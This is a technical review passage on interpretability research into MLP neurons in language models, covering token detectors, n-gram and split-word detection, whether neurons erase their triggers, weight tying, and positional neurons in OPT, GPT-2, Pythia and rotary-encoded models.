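Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found that the most common kind of neuron in the GPT-2 replications responds to a single word or part of a word. They call these unigram neurons. Most are in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates in the same model that respond to the same unigram. OPT-66B also has clear token detectors in layer 10.

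Alphabet neurons, a subclass, respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. The team found such neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters. An alphabet neuron would probably fail the OPT test, because many of the hundreds of tokens that begin with its letter activate the neuron to some degree.

Other neurons depend on the previous token. After finding one that fired whenever the previous token contained a comma, the team repeated its unigram tests with every label shifted by one position. This revealed many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6 of the 24-layer medium model. An MLP neuron can use information about the previous token only after attention has delivered it, so these neurons can't be among the simplest detectors in the first layers. They also aren't n-gram detectors. The comma neuron, for example, fires whatever token follows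 the comma, so it responds to thousands of different bigrams.

Token detectors may share even the first layer with neurons that respond to much broader features than single tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. The method uses the model's weights and a single sample text, and it found some neurons that did not activate on that sample.

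### Why the OPT and GPT-2 counts are not comparable

The OPT test uses only whether a neuron is on or off. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation a label explains, a score that depends on how common the token is. Suppose that a GELU neuron averages 5 on its token, with a variance of 1, and averages 0 on all other tokens, with a variance of 0.005. If β is the share of tokens that carry the label, the total variance is

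(1 − β) × 0.005 + β × 1 + β(1 − β) × 5²

The last term is the variance that the label explains. If the token makes up one in 1,000 tokens, this term is 0.0250 of a total of 0.0310, and the score is 0.81. If it makes up one in 10,000, the score falls to 0.33, although the neuron responds exactly as before, because small fluctuations on the other tokens now account for most of the variance. The OPT test would give the same result in both cases if the sample contained enough occurrences of the token.

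The two studies also searched different groups of neurons. Voita and colleagues tested the live neurons in the first half of each model, whether or not other models had similar ones. Gurnee and colleagues drew their families only from neurons with a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds, which left 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium. Their list would omit even a perfect detector of an unusual token if no model trained from another seed had one. Both studies are good evidence that neurons of this kind exist, but their numbers are a poor basis for judging whether OPT or GPT-2 has more of them.

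### What can a token detector add to the embedding?

The residual stream starts with a vector for the current token, called its embedding, so neurons that detect that token may seem redundant.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that unigram neurons form an "extended" embedding with more capacity, and they give examples involving spelling. A common word like "on" can have four tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space precedes it, and a tokenizer may also use the same letters as part of a longer word. Some neurons treat these variants alike, and others distinguish between them.

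Capacity can't fully explain why models have token-detecting neurons. The embedding has a separate vector for every token, and training can set each one freely, so the embedding could already include the output of any neuron whose activation depends only on the current token. In Pythia, this applies to every neuron in the first MLP layer, because that layer receives no output from attention.

Neurons might still help for at least two reasons. First, GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. These two uses can require different vectors, and an early neuron could adjust the input representation without affecting the scoring. Second, a neuron that fires on several spellings writes the same output for all of them, so what the model learns from the common form "weather" carries over to rarer forms. With embeddings alone, the model would have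 to learn this separately for each token. These studies provide no direct experimental support for either explanation, and the first wouldn't apply to a model with separate input and output vectors.

The need is clearer when the tokenizer has split a word. "Harvard" is a single token after a space, but without the space it becomes "Har" and "vard". The embedding of "vard" is the same wherever it occurs, so it cannot represent the university by itself, and the model has to combine the pieces. Anthropic's *softmax linear units* (2022) proposed the influential hypothesis that early MLP neurons do this, which is called detokenization. The paper also introduced an activation function that substantially increased the share of neurons with a recognisable meaning in randomised, blinded experiments, so its models may have cleaner detectors than models with GELU or ReLU.

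### Do single neurons detect n-grams?

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect compound words. They chose 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something else when they occur separately. For each compound, they looked for neurons that fire on the full pair but not when either word is paired with a different word.

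They found many neurons that separated the compound from these alternatives almost perfectly. But on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated n-grams. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to part of the phrase "International Covenant". When the team ran 10 billion tokens of training text through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", which made it look like a detector of a German word fragment.

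A model can still identify a compound by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each respond to 100 different bigrams with an activation of 1, and "social security" is the only bigram they share. Their activations add up to 3 on "social security" and to 1 on each of the other 297. This works well for n-grams because only one bigram can end at each position, so the sum never mixes responses to different bigrams. The team found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" from nearly all other token combinations, even though each neuron sometimes fired more strongly on something else.

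This way of storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. An idealised model of superposition predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases, and the early layers of the Pythia models had both. This is indirect evidence of superposition, since any highly selective neuron needs a high threshold, however many n-grams it responds to.

Voita and colleagues found OPT neurons dedicated to a few trigrams each, which seems to conflict with the Pythia results. Model size may explain part of the difference, since trigram coverage jumped at 30 billion parameters, far above the largest Pythia model in the 2023 study. Within the Pythia range, however, larger models didn't seem to need fewer neurons to represent a compound word. The amount of text tested also matters. A neuron that responds to three common forms of "weather" is unlikely to fail the OPT test on a larger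 sample, because thousands of activations already support the result. But if a neuron appears to detect a trigram that occurred only twice, more text could easily show that it responds to dozens of others.

N-gram detection also happens in later layers. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that activates on German text. In the trained model, later layers rely on this neuron to recognise and continue common German trigrams. When the team fixed the neuron's activation at its average for English text, the prediction error on a selected set of trigrams more than doubled. The model had learned the trigrams early in training, before its predictions of them depended on the neuron.

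In this case, the n-grams do not correspond to single neurons. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the German neuron reduces false positives, since a group of neurons shared by many n-grams will sometimes partly activate on unrelated text. They chose trigrams on which the German neuron had a large effect, so the result doesn't show that German n-grams in general depend on it.

### How models join split words

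More recent work has studied whole layers instead of individual neurons. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) decoded the residual stream at the last token of a split word and usually recovered the full word after three to five layers. Some words took up to 15 layers, and 23% of multi-token words were never recovered.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama 2, a gated model with 7 billion parameters. They took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for instance "poor" into "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector the model computes for the unsplit word. A cosine similarity near 1 means the model has joined the pieces.

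They then compared words that share their last piece. The model joined "po" and "or" well, but did poorly with "err" and "or". In the second of the model's 32 layers, the team replaced the attention output at "or" in the "error" run with the one from the "poor" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the other word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output moved it only 1% of the way, while replacing the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention evidently brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the current one.

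Busigin and Pinter found that removing that MLP layer's output at the last piece lowered the average similarity from 0.95 to 0.78. As they gradually scaled the output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly. They conclude that the layer doesn't look words up as separate entries in a memory. If they are right, this is evidence against dedicated word detectors.

The experiment can't answer that question because it scales the layer's output after each neuron has fired or not fired. Even if a single neuron detected "po" followed by "or" and wrote the vector for "poor", halving its output would halve the vector it adds, and the similarity would change gradually. A better test would be to record individual activations as the incoming signal from attention grows stronger, because a detector would switch on at some threshold.

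Both stages appeared in all twelve models tested, which came from eight model families. Most of the joining took one to five layers in models with rotary position embeddings, like Llama, and five to ten in models with a learned vector for each position, like OPT and GPT-2. GPT-2's previous-token neurons are at roughly the depth where these results suggest joining would happen, but that doesn't show that the neurons do the joining. The experiments also leave out the words for which joining matters most, such as rare names and technical terms, because these have no single-token version to compare against.

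### Token detection in gated models

A version of the OPT test for gated models would need to set a cut-off for "active" and treat positive and negative activations separately. If it combined them, a neuron with large positive values on one word and large negative values on an unrelated word would look like a detector of both.

The gate could make detection more precise. Gerstner and Schütze describe neurons whose two sets of input weights are nearly perpendicular but still detect the same concept, which they call double checking. A neuron that reads only x₁ responds positively to half of all possible input directions. If the gate reads x₁ and the other weights read x₂, both readings are positive for only a quarter of them. Most neurons in the 12 gated models they studied had nearly perpendicular input weights. But their detailed examples come from the last few layers and concern words the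 model may predict next, so the examples don't show whether early neurons use the same arrangement to detect the current token.

The clearest evidence of token-level selectivity in gated models concerns function words. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examines a few neurons per layer that respond very differently to similar inputs. In several model families, these neurons separate tokens such as determiners and prepositions through different negative values of the gate reading. Clamping only these negative values made the models much worse at prediction and grammar tests, with the strongest effects in early layers. The researchers had to clamp far more of the other neurons to harm prediction as much, and doing so reduced performance on grammar tests less. A test that counts only strongly active neurons would miss this selectivity, because the neurons distinguish the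 words while their gates are nearly closed.

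## Do neurons erase the token that activated them?

The residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one. Information about the current token could fade as the layers add other information, but Voita and colleagues argue that OPT also removes it directly. For over 80% of token detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that activate the neuron, so when the neuron fires, it subtracts some of the information about the current token from the stream. Voita and colleagues believed this was the first known mechanism in language models that specialises in removing information from the stream.

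Like Geva and colleagues, they use the unembedding to convert a neuron's output weights into a score for each token, but they look at the lowest scores as well as the highest. The "weather" neuron in layer 5 of OPT-66B gives "patterns" a score of 0.11 and "weather" a score of −0.07. The "school" neuron in layer 10 promotes "girl" and "boy", and its lowest scores, from −0.12 to −0.15, are all for forms of "school".

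The tokens a neuron suppresses most are not always the ones that activate it. The "weather" neuron suppresses the unrelated fragments "bart" and "antry" slightly more than "weather". The neuron that detects "he", "him" and "himself" most strongly suppresses "his", which does not activate it.

The 80% figure is based only on signs. If the signs were random, about half would be negative, and with thousands of detectors, chance can't explain 80%. But half is the right baseline only if these neurons don't tend to lower the scores of common words in general. A better comparison would use equally common words that don't activate the neuron. The sign also doesn't measure how much of the token's original vector is removed.

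A token detector also cannot easily erase all trace of its token. If a neuron fires only on "weather", anything it writes is evidence that the token was "weather". Suppose the token's embedding is (1, 0) and the neuron adds (−0.5, 0.8). The stream becomes (0.5, 0.8). The neuron has removed half of the original vector, but the second entry now identifies the token too.

GPT-2 small shows this difference between a token's embedding and its identity. *Copy Suppression* (2023) deleted the embedding from the stream just after the first MLP layer, and the average prediction error on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. What the first block had added to the stream must therefore have carried enough information about the token.

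### Erasing the input or preventing a repeat?

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding, a common practice called weight tying. The parameter count of the smallest OPT model indicates that OPT does the same. Its 12 blocks hold about 85 million weights, its position vectors hold 1.6 million, and one matrix with 768 numbers for each of roughly 50,000 tokens holds another 38 million. These add up to the advertised 125 million. A second matrix would bring the total to about 163 million.

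Pythia-160M has blocks of the same size but separate input and output embedding matrices. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 162.3 million parameters, or 123.7 million if it shared one matrix. A second matrix would add less than 1% to OPT-66B, so its advertised size doesn't show whether it has one. It probably shares one matrix too, since the OPT models belong to one series.

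Weight tying makes trigger removal ambiguous. Let e be a token's embedding, u its unembedding vector and w the output weights of a neuron that fires on it. A negative e · w means the neuron writes against the input representation, while a negative u · w means it lowers the token's logit, and with it the chance that the token immediately repeats. Weight tying makes e and u the same vector, so the two products are always equal. The negative values for "weather" could therefore mean that the neuron erases the input, or that it prevents the model from repeating "weather" immediately.

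In a model with a shared embedding and unembedding matrix, the stream begins as e, and the product of e with itself is its squared length, which is always positive. Unless something counteracts it, the embedding raises the logit of the token the model has just read. *Copy Suppression* lists the need to offset this effect as one of three speculative explanations for attention heads that lower the logits of tokens already present in the text. It notes that this can't explain such heads in models with separate matrices, although the strongest ones it found were in models with a shared matrix. The paper's explanation concerns attention heads, but the same pressure would act on MLP neurons.

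Work on weight tying gives some support to the repeat reading. Lopardo and colleagues compared a version of OLMo-1B that shares one matrix between input and output with a later version that has two separate matrices. After they fitted a linear map between the two models' vectors, the tokens' shared vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with their separate output vectors but only 0.525 with their separate input vectors. In another training run with a shared matrix, about 70% of the gradient reaching it during the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. If OPT is similar, its vector for "weather" mainly reflects the word's role as a prediction.

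However, most of the OPT examples are in early layers, where reading a neuron's output as a change in the prediction is risky. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a translator for each layer that maps the stream to the model's final prediction. At the input, the translated prediction still differed from the final one by about 9.2 bits in the model with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits in the model with separate ones, so early vectors were especially hard to translate with the shared matrix. The two OLMo versions also had different training data, and each was trained only once. We can't tell from these results which reading is right for OPT.

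### How separate matrices could settle the question

In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's embedding can differ from their dot product with its unembedding vector. Suppose that "weather" has the embedding (1, 0) and the unembedding vector (0, 1). A neuron with output weights (−1, 0) removes the input representation without changing the logit of "weather". A neuron with output weights (0, −1) lowers the logit without changing the input representation.

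Real models come close to this example. Lopardo and colleagues found that, before any fitting, the average cosine between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012 in the version of OLMo-1B with two matrices and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. So a neuron that writes against one vector doesn't necessarily write against the other.

A researcher could run the OPT test for token detectors on Pythia, with a cut-off suited to GELU, and compute e · w and u · w for each detector. If the detectors erase their trigger token, e · w should be mostly negative, whereas if they prevent repeats, u · w should be. If the pressure to remove the trigger comes from OPT's shared embedding and unembedding matrix, removal should also be weaker in Pythia, where the embedding by itself does little to promote a repeat.

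Silencing the detectors would give more convincing evidence than either product. If they erase their triggers, the current token should become easier to recover from later layers, and if they prevent repeats, the model should assign more probability to an immediate repeat. The OPT claim is based on weights alone.

Gurnee and colleagues checked whether a shared matrix explained one of their results by repeating the analysis on five Pythia models, and they found largely the same pattern. However, the check concerned late neurons that promote or suppress sets of tokens, not early token detectors.

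The closest evidence on early neurons comes from informal case studies by Gerstner and Schütze, who interpreted the weights of some OLMo-7B neurons using the input embeddings as well as the unembedding. One early neuron activates on "Egypt". Under the unembedding, its output weights promote "ian", as in "Egyptian", but under the input embeddings, all three of its weight vectors match "Egypt". The neuron apparently strengthens the representation of the current token instead of erasing it, while also promoting a continuation.

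In gated models, the output weights alone don't show whether a neuron erases its token. An "Italy" neuron in the same layer has output weights that point against "Italy", but its second set of input weights does too, so its activation on "Italy" is negative. The two negative signs cancel, and the neuron adds "Italy" to the stream. Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons unsystematically, often because they responded to a name, so the examples can't show how common such behaviour is, but they do show that the two matrices can give different descriptions of one neuron.

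### Enrichment and depletion in gated models

For their main analysis, Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output weights, without using tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a model with ReLU or GELU, a neuron with a cosine near 1 adds more of the direction it detects, which they call enrichment, while one with a cosine near −1 reduces that direction, which they call depletion.

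For gated neurons, they compare the output weights with both the gate weights and the second set of input weights, which they call linear input weights. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 or −0.5, which gives six classes:

| Class | Linear input and output weights | Gate and output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | beyond ±0.5 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | within ±0.5 |
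| Depletion | below −0.5 | beyond ±0.5 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | within ±0.5 |
| Proportional change | within ±0.5 | beyond ±0.5 |
| Orthogonal output | within ±0.5 | within ±0.5 |

The sign in the last column doesn't matter. Reversing both the linear input weights and the output weights reverses the sign of the cosine between gate and output, but leaves the neuron's effect unchanged because the two minus signs cancel.

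In the conditional classes, the gate determines whether the neuron acts. Suppose the linear input and output weights both represent "review", and the gate opens only when a verb is likely to come next. When the gate is open and the stream already contains "review", a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens it and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. If the stream instead contains the opposite of "review", the enrichment neuron strengthens that opposite and the depletion neuron weakens it.

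Across 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median cosine similarity between a neuron's linear input and output weights was positive in early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, with up to 50% doing so in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons.

The shift toward depletion in later layers mostly involves neurons with moderate cosines. In OLMo-7B, the two enrichment classes contain 122,607 of the 352,256 neurons (35%), while the two depletion classes contain only 13,330 (4%). Among the highlighted cases, conditional depletion is most concentrated in layer 9 of the 16-layer OLMo-1B, where it accounts for 17% of the neurons.

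The 0.5 threshold also hides weaker relationships. Two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a neuron with a cosine of −0.2 is far from random but still counts as orthogonal. In the paper's plots, neurons classed as orthogonal often cluster above or below zero rather than around it.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the text mentions Ireland, and that late depletion neurons remove information no longer needed for the prediction. These hypotheses are based on weights and have not yet been tested with the planned ablation experiments.

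### Does this contradict the OPT result?

Gerstner and Schütze argue that their results are reason to question whether the OPT and GPT-2 findings generalize, since depletion appears late in gated models. They also caution that OPT's trigger-removing detectors may not be depletion neurons in their sense. A neuron can write against its trigger and still count as an enrichment neuron.

A neuron can write against the token that activates it even when its input and output weights have a high cosine similarity, because the input weights need not point directly at the token. For example, a simple ungated neuron might have input weights (2, −1) and output weights (1, −2), and a token might be represented by (1, 1). The token's dot product with the input weights is 2 − 1 = 1, so it activates the neuron. Its dot product with the output weights is 1 − 2 = −1, so the neuron writes against the token.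 The dot product of the two sets of weights is 4 and both have length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8.

There is a similar disagreement over an OLMo-7B neuron in layer 29 of 32 that activates on "YouTube". Its output weights rank "YouTube" almost last in the vocabulary and promote "views" and "channels". OPT's "school" neuron has the same pattern, but Gerstner and Schütze class the "YouTube" neuron as orthogonal output.

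The samples differ even more than the measures. Token detectors are a tiny fraction of OPT-66B's neurons, while the study of gated models covers every neuron. All of OPT's detectors could remove their triggers without noticeably changing any layer's median. The gated results are therefore evidence against the idea that early MLP layers mainly remove information, but they provide little evidence about token detectors in particular.

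Weight tying doesn't seem to explain the pattern in gated models. The cosine uses neither embedding matrix, and the 12 models include some with tied embeddings and some without. Llama-3.2 uses a shared matrix, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), while Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3 among the models with separate ones.

Neither team applied the other's measure to its own models. Computing the cosines takes less than a minute per model on Gerstner and Schütze's hardware, and OPT's weights are public. Computing them for OPT's token detectors would show how many count as depletion neurons. Finding token detectors in the gated models would then show whether they suppress the tokens that activate them, even though the neurons around them generally tend toward enrichment.

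### GPT-2 neurons that are almost always active

The disagreement with GPT-2 is more direct, because Gurnee and colleagues computed the same kind of cosine. They found that almost all neurons that activate very often have input and output weights in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, whereas gated models tend toward depletion at the end. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't fully understand this result.

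These neurons can't be removing a particular trigger, since they fire on most tokens. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, so a neuron that is nearly always active behaves almost linearly. Suppose its input weights have length 1, its bias is 5 and its output weights are −0.5 times its input weights. If two tokens give weighted sums of 4 and 2 before the bias, the activations are about 9 and 7, and the neuron subtracts about 4.5 and 3.5 along the direction of its input weights.

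If we ignore normalisation, the values left in the stream are −0.5 and −1.5, so the difference between the tokens has shrunk from 2 to 1. The neuron compresses one direction of the stream for nearly every token. Real neurons also write to other directions, because the cosine between their input and output weights is seldom below about −0.8. At that value, 64% of the squared length of the output weights lies along the input direction.

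Gurnee and colleagues plot the relationship for two GPT-2 models and for Pythia-160M. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a need to cancel the shared embedding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The frequently active neurons also rarely have close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds, possibly because they behave almost linearly. A group of linear neurons can divide the same overall operation among its members in many ways, so two models could compress the same directions without having any matching neurons.

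## Which neurons track a token's position?

A positional neuron's activation depends mainly on the token's position in the text rather than on which token it is. In OPT and GPT-2, the residual stream contains learned position vectors, so even neurons in the first MLP layer can respond to position.

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text. They then searched all the OPT models in their study, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, for neurons whose activation depends on position.

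### How much does position reveal about a neuron?

They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are a token's position and whether the neuron is active. Let f_pos be the share of texts in which the neuron fires at a given position, f its average over all positions, and T the number of positions. Then

I = (1/T) Σ [f_pos log(f_pos/f) + (1 − f_pos) log((1 − f_pos)/(1 − f))]

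where the sum runs over all positions and 0 × log 0 counts as zero. The texts were Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, each filling OPT's whole context of T = 2,048 tokens. A neuron counted as positional if I was above 0.05.

If a neuron fires at every position in the first half of the context and never in the second half, f is 0.5 and every position contributes log 2. With natural logarithms, I is 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with them). A neuron that fires only on the first 1% of positions has

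I = 0.01 × log(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.056

and just passes. One that fires on the first 10 tokens only has an I of about 0.031 and fails, although position determines its activation completely. Because this neuron is nearly always off, there is little uncertainty for position to remove. A neuron of this type has to fire on at least the first 18 tokens to pass. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, and with base 2 the first 12 would be enough. Either way, the threshold probably excludes some of the neurons that prompted the search.

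Neurons that depend more on the text than on position can also pass the threshold. Suppose a neuron fires 70% of the time in the first half of the context and 30% of the time in the second. Its mutual information is 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6, or about 0.082, so it passes. But a neuron that is active half the time could reach 0.69, so knowing the position removes only 12% of the uncertainty about whether this one fires. Dividing I by the highest value possible at the neuron's overall firing rate would correct both problems. The result would be 1 for the neuron that fires on the first 10 tokens and 0.12 for this one.

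The content of text also varies with position. Program files often start with import statements, for example, so a neuron that detects them could look positional if the sampled texts start at the beginning of files. Voita and colleagues guarded against this by looking for activation patterns that stay the same across different kinds of text.

### Four activation patterns in OPT

The team sorted positional neurons by how their activation frequency changes over the context. Each pattern has a strong and a weak version.

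| Pattern | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | switches repeatedly between always active and never active | switches between almost always and almost never active |
| Both extremes | always active in one range and never in another, usually on either side of a single position | almost always active in one range and almost never in another |
| One extreme | has a range where it is always active or one where it never is, but not both | comes close to one extreme |
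| Other | frequency depends on position without staying at 0 or 1, and neighbouring positions have similar values | the same, but neighbouring positions differ more |

Whether a strong oscillating neuron is active depends only on the token's position. The second layer of OPT-125M has ten such neurons. Their active ranges are similar but shifted relative to each other in a regular order, so together they cover all positions and none is redundant.

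Such neurons can encode a position in combination. Suppose three neurons each stay on for three positions and off for the next three, and each starts one position later than the last. With 1 for on and 0 for off, positions 1 to 6 produce the distinct patterns 100, 110, 111, 011, 001 and 000. The cycle starts again at position 7. A fourth neuron that switches on at position 7 and stays on distinguishes the second cycle from the first, so four neurons are enough to identify 12 positions.

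Voita and colleagues argue that small OPT models combine oscillating neurons with single-switch neurons in much this way, and can therefore compute a token's position quite accurately. They recorded activations but didn't silence any of these neurons, so their results show that position information is available in the MLP layers, but not how much the models' predictions depend on it.

### Why do larger OPT models lack oscillating neurons?

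In OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, oscillating neurons are the most common positional type. Larger models have none and instead have neurons of the two "extreme" types. Between 13 billion and 66 billion parameters, neurons that reach only one extreme become more common relative to those that reach both. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on exact positions and probably use something more meaningful.

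Positional neurons become more and then less common twice across the layers, once in roughly the first third of the model and again in the rest, where the patterns are weaker. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes are typical of the first stage, and oscillating neurons are typical of the second. The first stage coincides with the layers that contain dead neurons and n-gram detectors, so the team hypothesizes that models first use position to detect local patterns and later to handle longer contexts.

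The team also trained a 125M model and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had strong positional neurons each time, but oscillating ones only after 300,000 batches. The training text had only 3 billion tokens, so 300,000 batches could avoid repeating text only if they averaged no more than 10,000 tokens each, or about five full-length texts. If the batches were larger, the model must have seen the same text repeatedly. The oscillating neurons may therefore need many weight updates rather than a lot of new text.

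If so, the trend with size has another possible explanation. Developers often train larger models with larger batches, which means fewer updates for the same amount of text. If Meta did this with OPT, training may have ended for the larger models before oscillating neurons could form. Training a large model for as many updates as a small one would help distinguish this explanation from a real change in how larger models use position.

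### Positional neurons without a position encoding

Language models can learn the positions of tokens without being given them. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without a position encoding. The model without one had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model with learned position vectors.

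The team then trained small networks, called probes, to predict each token's position from the residual stream. In the model without a positional encoding, the probe for the first layer did no better than chance, but information about position appeared in the stream within four layers. By the middle of the model, the probe was about as accurate as the one for the model with learned vectors. It was most accurate near the start of the text.

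Haviv and colleagues suspect that the positional information comes from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a model can estimate how many tokens it can attend to, it can also estimate the current position. In line with this, a model that attends in both directions failed without a positional encoding, with a perplexity of 147 compared with about 4 for versions that had one.

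The mask could, for example, produce a positional neuron through an attention head (one of the separate units that make up an attention layer) that spreads its attention evenly over the n available tokens. If only the first token carries a recognisable feature, that feature appears in the head's output with strength 1/n. A neuron with an input weight of −1 on this feature and a bias of 0.01 fires when 1/n is below 0.01, which is from position 101 onwards. This neuron belongs to the "both extremes" type.

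Voita and colleagues found neurons of this type when they trained a second 125M model without a position encoding. After 300,000 batches, it had many strong positional neurons but, unlike the model with an encoding, no oscillating ones. The example suggests that this is because the strength 1/n only falls as the text goes on, so a neuron that compares it with a threshold can switch only once. The strength also falls by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 but by only a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001, which makes late boundaries hard to place. A learned position vector can rise and fall many times along the direction that a neuron reads, so a single threshold can create several active ranges.

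Nobody has checked whether real models use this mechanism, and later layers could in principle combine several single-switch neurons into an oscillating one. But the experiment shows that positional neurons can form without learned position vectors, at least in one small model.

### Which positional neurons recur in GPT-2?

Gurnee and colleagues applied the mutual-information measure to the GPT-2 replications and found neurons with various positional patterns, mostly in the first three layers (0 to 2). They also show 20 positional neurons in GPT-2 small that have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds. These counterparts are better evidence for recurrence than the OPT results, which come from only one model of each size. The GPT-2 results also show that the family doesn't depend on ReLU.

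OPT has positional neurons in later layers too. GPT-2 may not, but the difference could also come from the method, since the GPT-2 families include only neurons with close counterparts in other seeds. A group of positional neurons could recur without any of its members having a match, because correlation is a demanding test, especially for oscillating neurons. Suppose two models each have ten oscillating neurons, evenly spaced over a cycle of the same length, and each neuron is on for half of the cycle. Each neuron's nearest counterpart is then at most a twentieth of a cycle out of step, and their correlation is at least 0.8. But if the cycles differ in length, the correlation can be close to zero even though both groups encode position equally well.

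Gurnee and colleagues were surprised to find positional neurons because the position vectors could have included the same information from the start. Token detectors raise the same puzzle, but weight tying can't help explain positional neurons, because position vectors aren't used to score the next token. A positional neuron might still be useful because it writes the same output at every position in its range, whereas the model would have to learn each position vector separately. There is no experimental evidence for this yet.

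### Neurons that respond to the start of a sequence

Among the universal neurons of GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a sequence. Such neurons also made up most of those with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium. Since weight decay makes large weights costly, this suggests that the model benefits from them, but it doesn't show how. (Neurons that steer attention heads towards the BOS token from later positions are a separate group.)

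Calling these neurons universal is somewhat odd, because the correlations between seeds leave out the BOS token. The matches must therefore come from how the neurons vary on other tokens, where they presumably respond much less. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variation, so tiny fluctuations can produce a high value. The 105 neurons may also match well on the BOS token, but the correlations don't measure this.

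It is also unclear whether BOS neurons are positional neurons or token detectors. The BOS token normally appears only at the start of a text, so either kind of neuron would activate there. Researchers could distinguish the two by putting the BOS token in the middle of a text or starting a text with a different token. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such a test for these neurons.

### Why positional neurons don't fit the key-value memory view

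Strong positional neurons contradict the first half of Geva and colleagues' claim, that each key matches patterns in text. If a neuron fires between positions 500 and 600 regardless of the words, the texts that activate it have no such pattern in common.

Geva and colleagues found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons they sampled, but their sample could easily have missed positional neurons. The ten oscillating neurons in the second layer of OPT-125M are about 0.3% of that layer's 3,072 neurons. If positional neurons were equally rare in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a random sample of 160 would have a 59% chance of containing none. Annotators who see only the text might also mistake a coincidence for a pattern.

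The evidence against the second half, that each value favours likely next tokens, is weaker. Voita and colleagues report no measurements of positional neurons' output weights, and in early layers, projecting those weights through the unembedding could miss a meaningful effect on the prediction.

Positional neurons are an exception to the original claim about text and next tokens, though they seem to be a small minority. One could broaden the memory view to include them by counting a position vector as a pattern and an instruction to later layers as a value, but the view would then no longer explain much about what neurons do.

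### Do models with rotary encoding have positional neurons?

Most current open models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position encoding, as does Pythia. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by comparing a vector from one with a vector from the other. Rotary encoding first rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. If the angle is 10° per position, the rotations at positions 50 and 53 differ by 30°, as do those at 100 and 103. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the tokens, and the model adds no position vector to the residual stream.

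Literature searches found no count of positional neurons in Pythia, Llama, Qwen or any other rotary model, though one may exist. Gurnee and colleagues included Pythia-160M in their correlation experiments but report positional neurons only for GPT-2. The evidence that positional neurons recur is therefore limited to OPT models of different sizes and GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, all of which learn a vector for each position, and the small model without a position encoding. Whether positional neurons exist in rotary models, the most common current design, is an open question.

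In Pythia, the first MLP layer can't contain positional neurons, because it receives neither a position vector nor the output of attention. Later layers could, because absolute position enters the residual stream of rotary models. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured its influence on attention scores in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They fitted the scores with a separate value for each distance between tokens, then measured how much more of the variation absolute position could explain. In Llama-3.2-3B, this was about 30% for the first five positions, 8% for the next seven and 0.3% from position 200 onwards. The other two models gave similar results.

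With rotary embeddings, an attention score can depend on a token's absolute position only if the query or key vector already does before rotation. Both vectors are computed from the residual stream, so if the score does depend on absolute position, the residual stream must contain that information, and MLP neurons could use it too.

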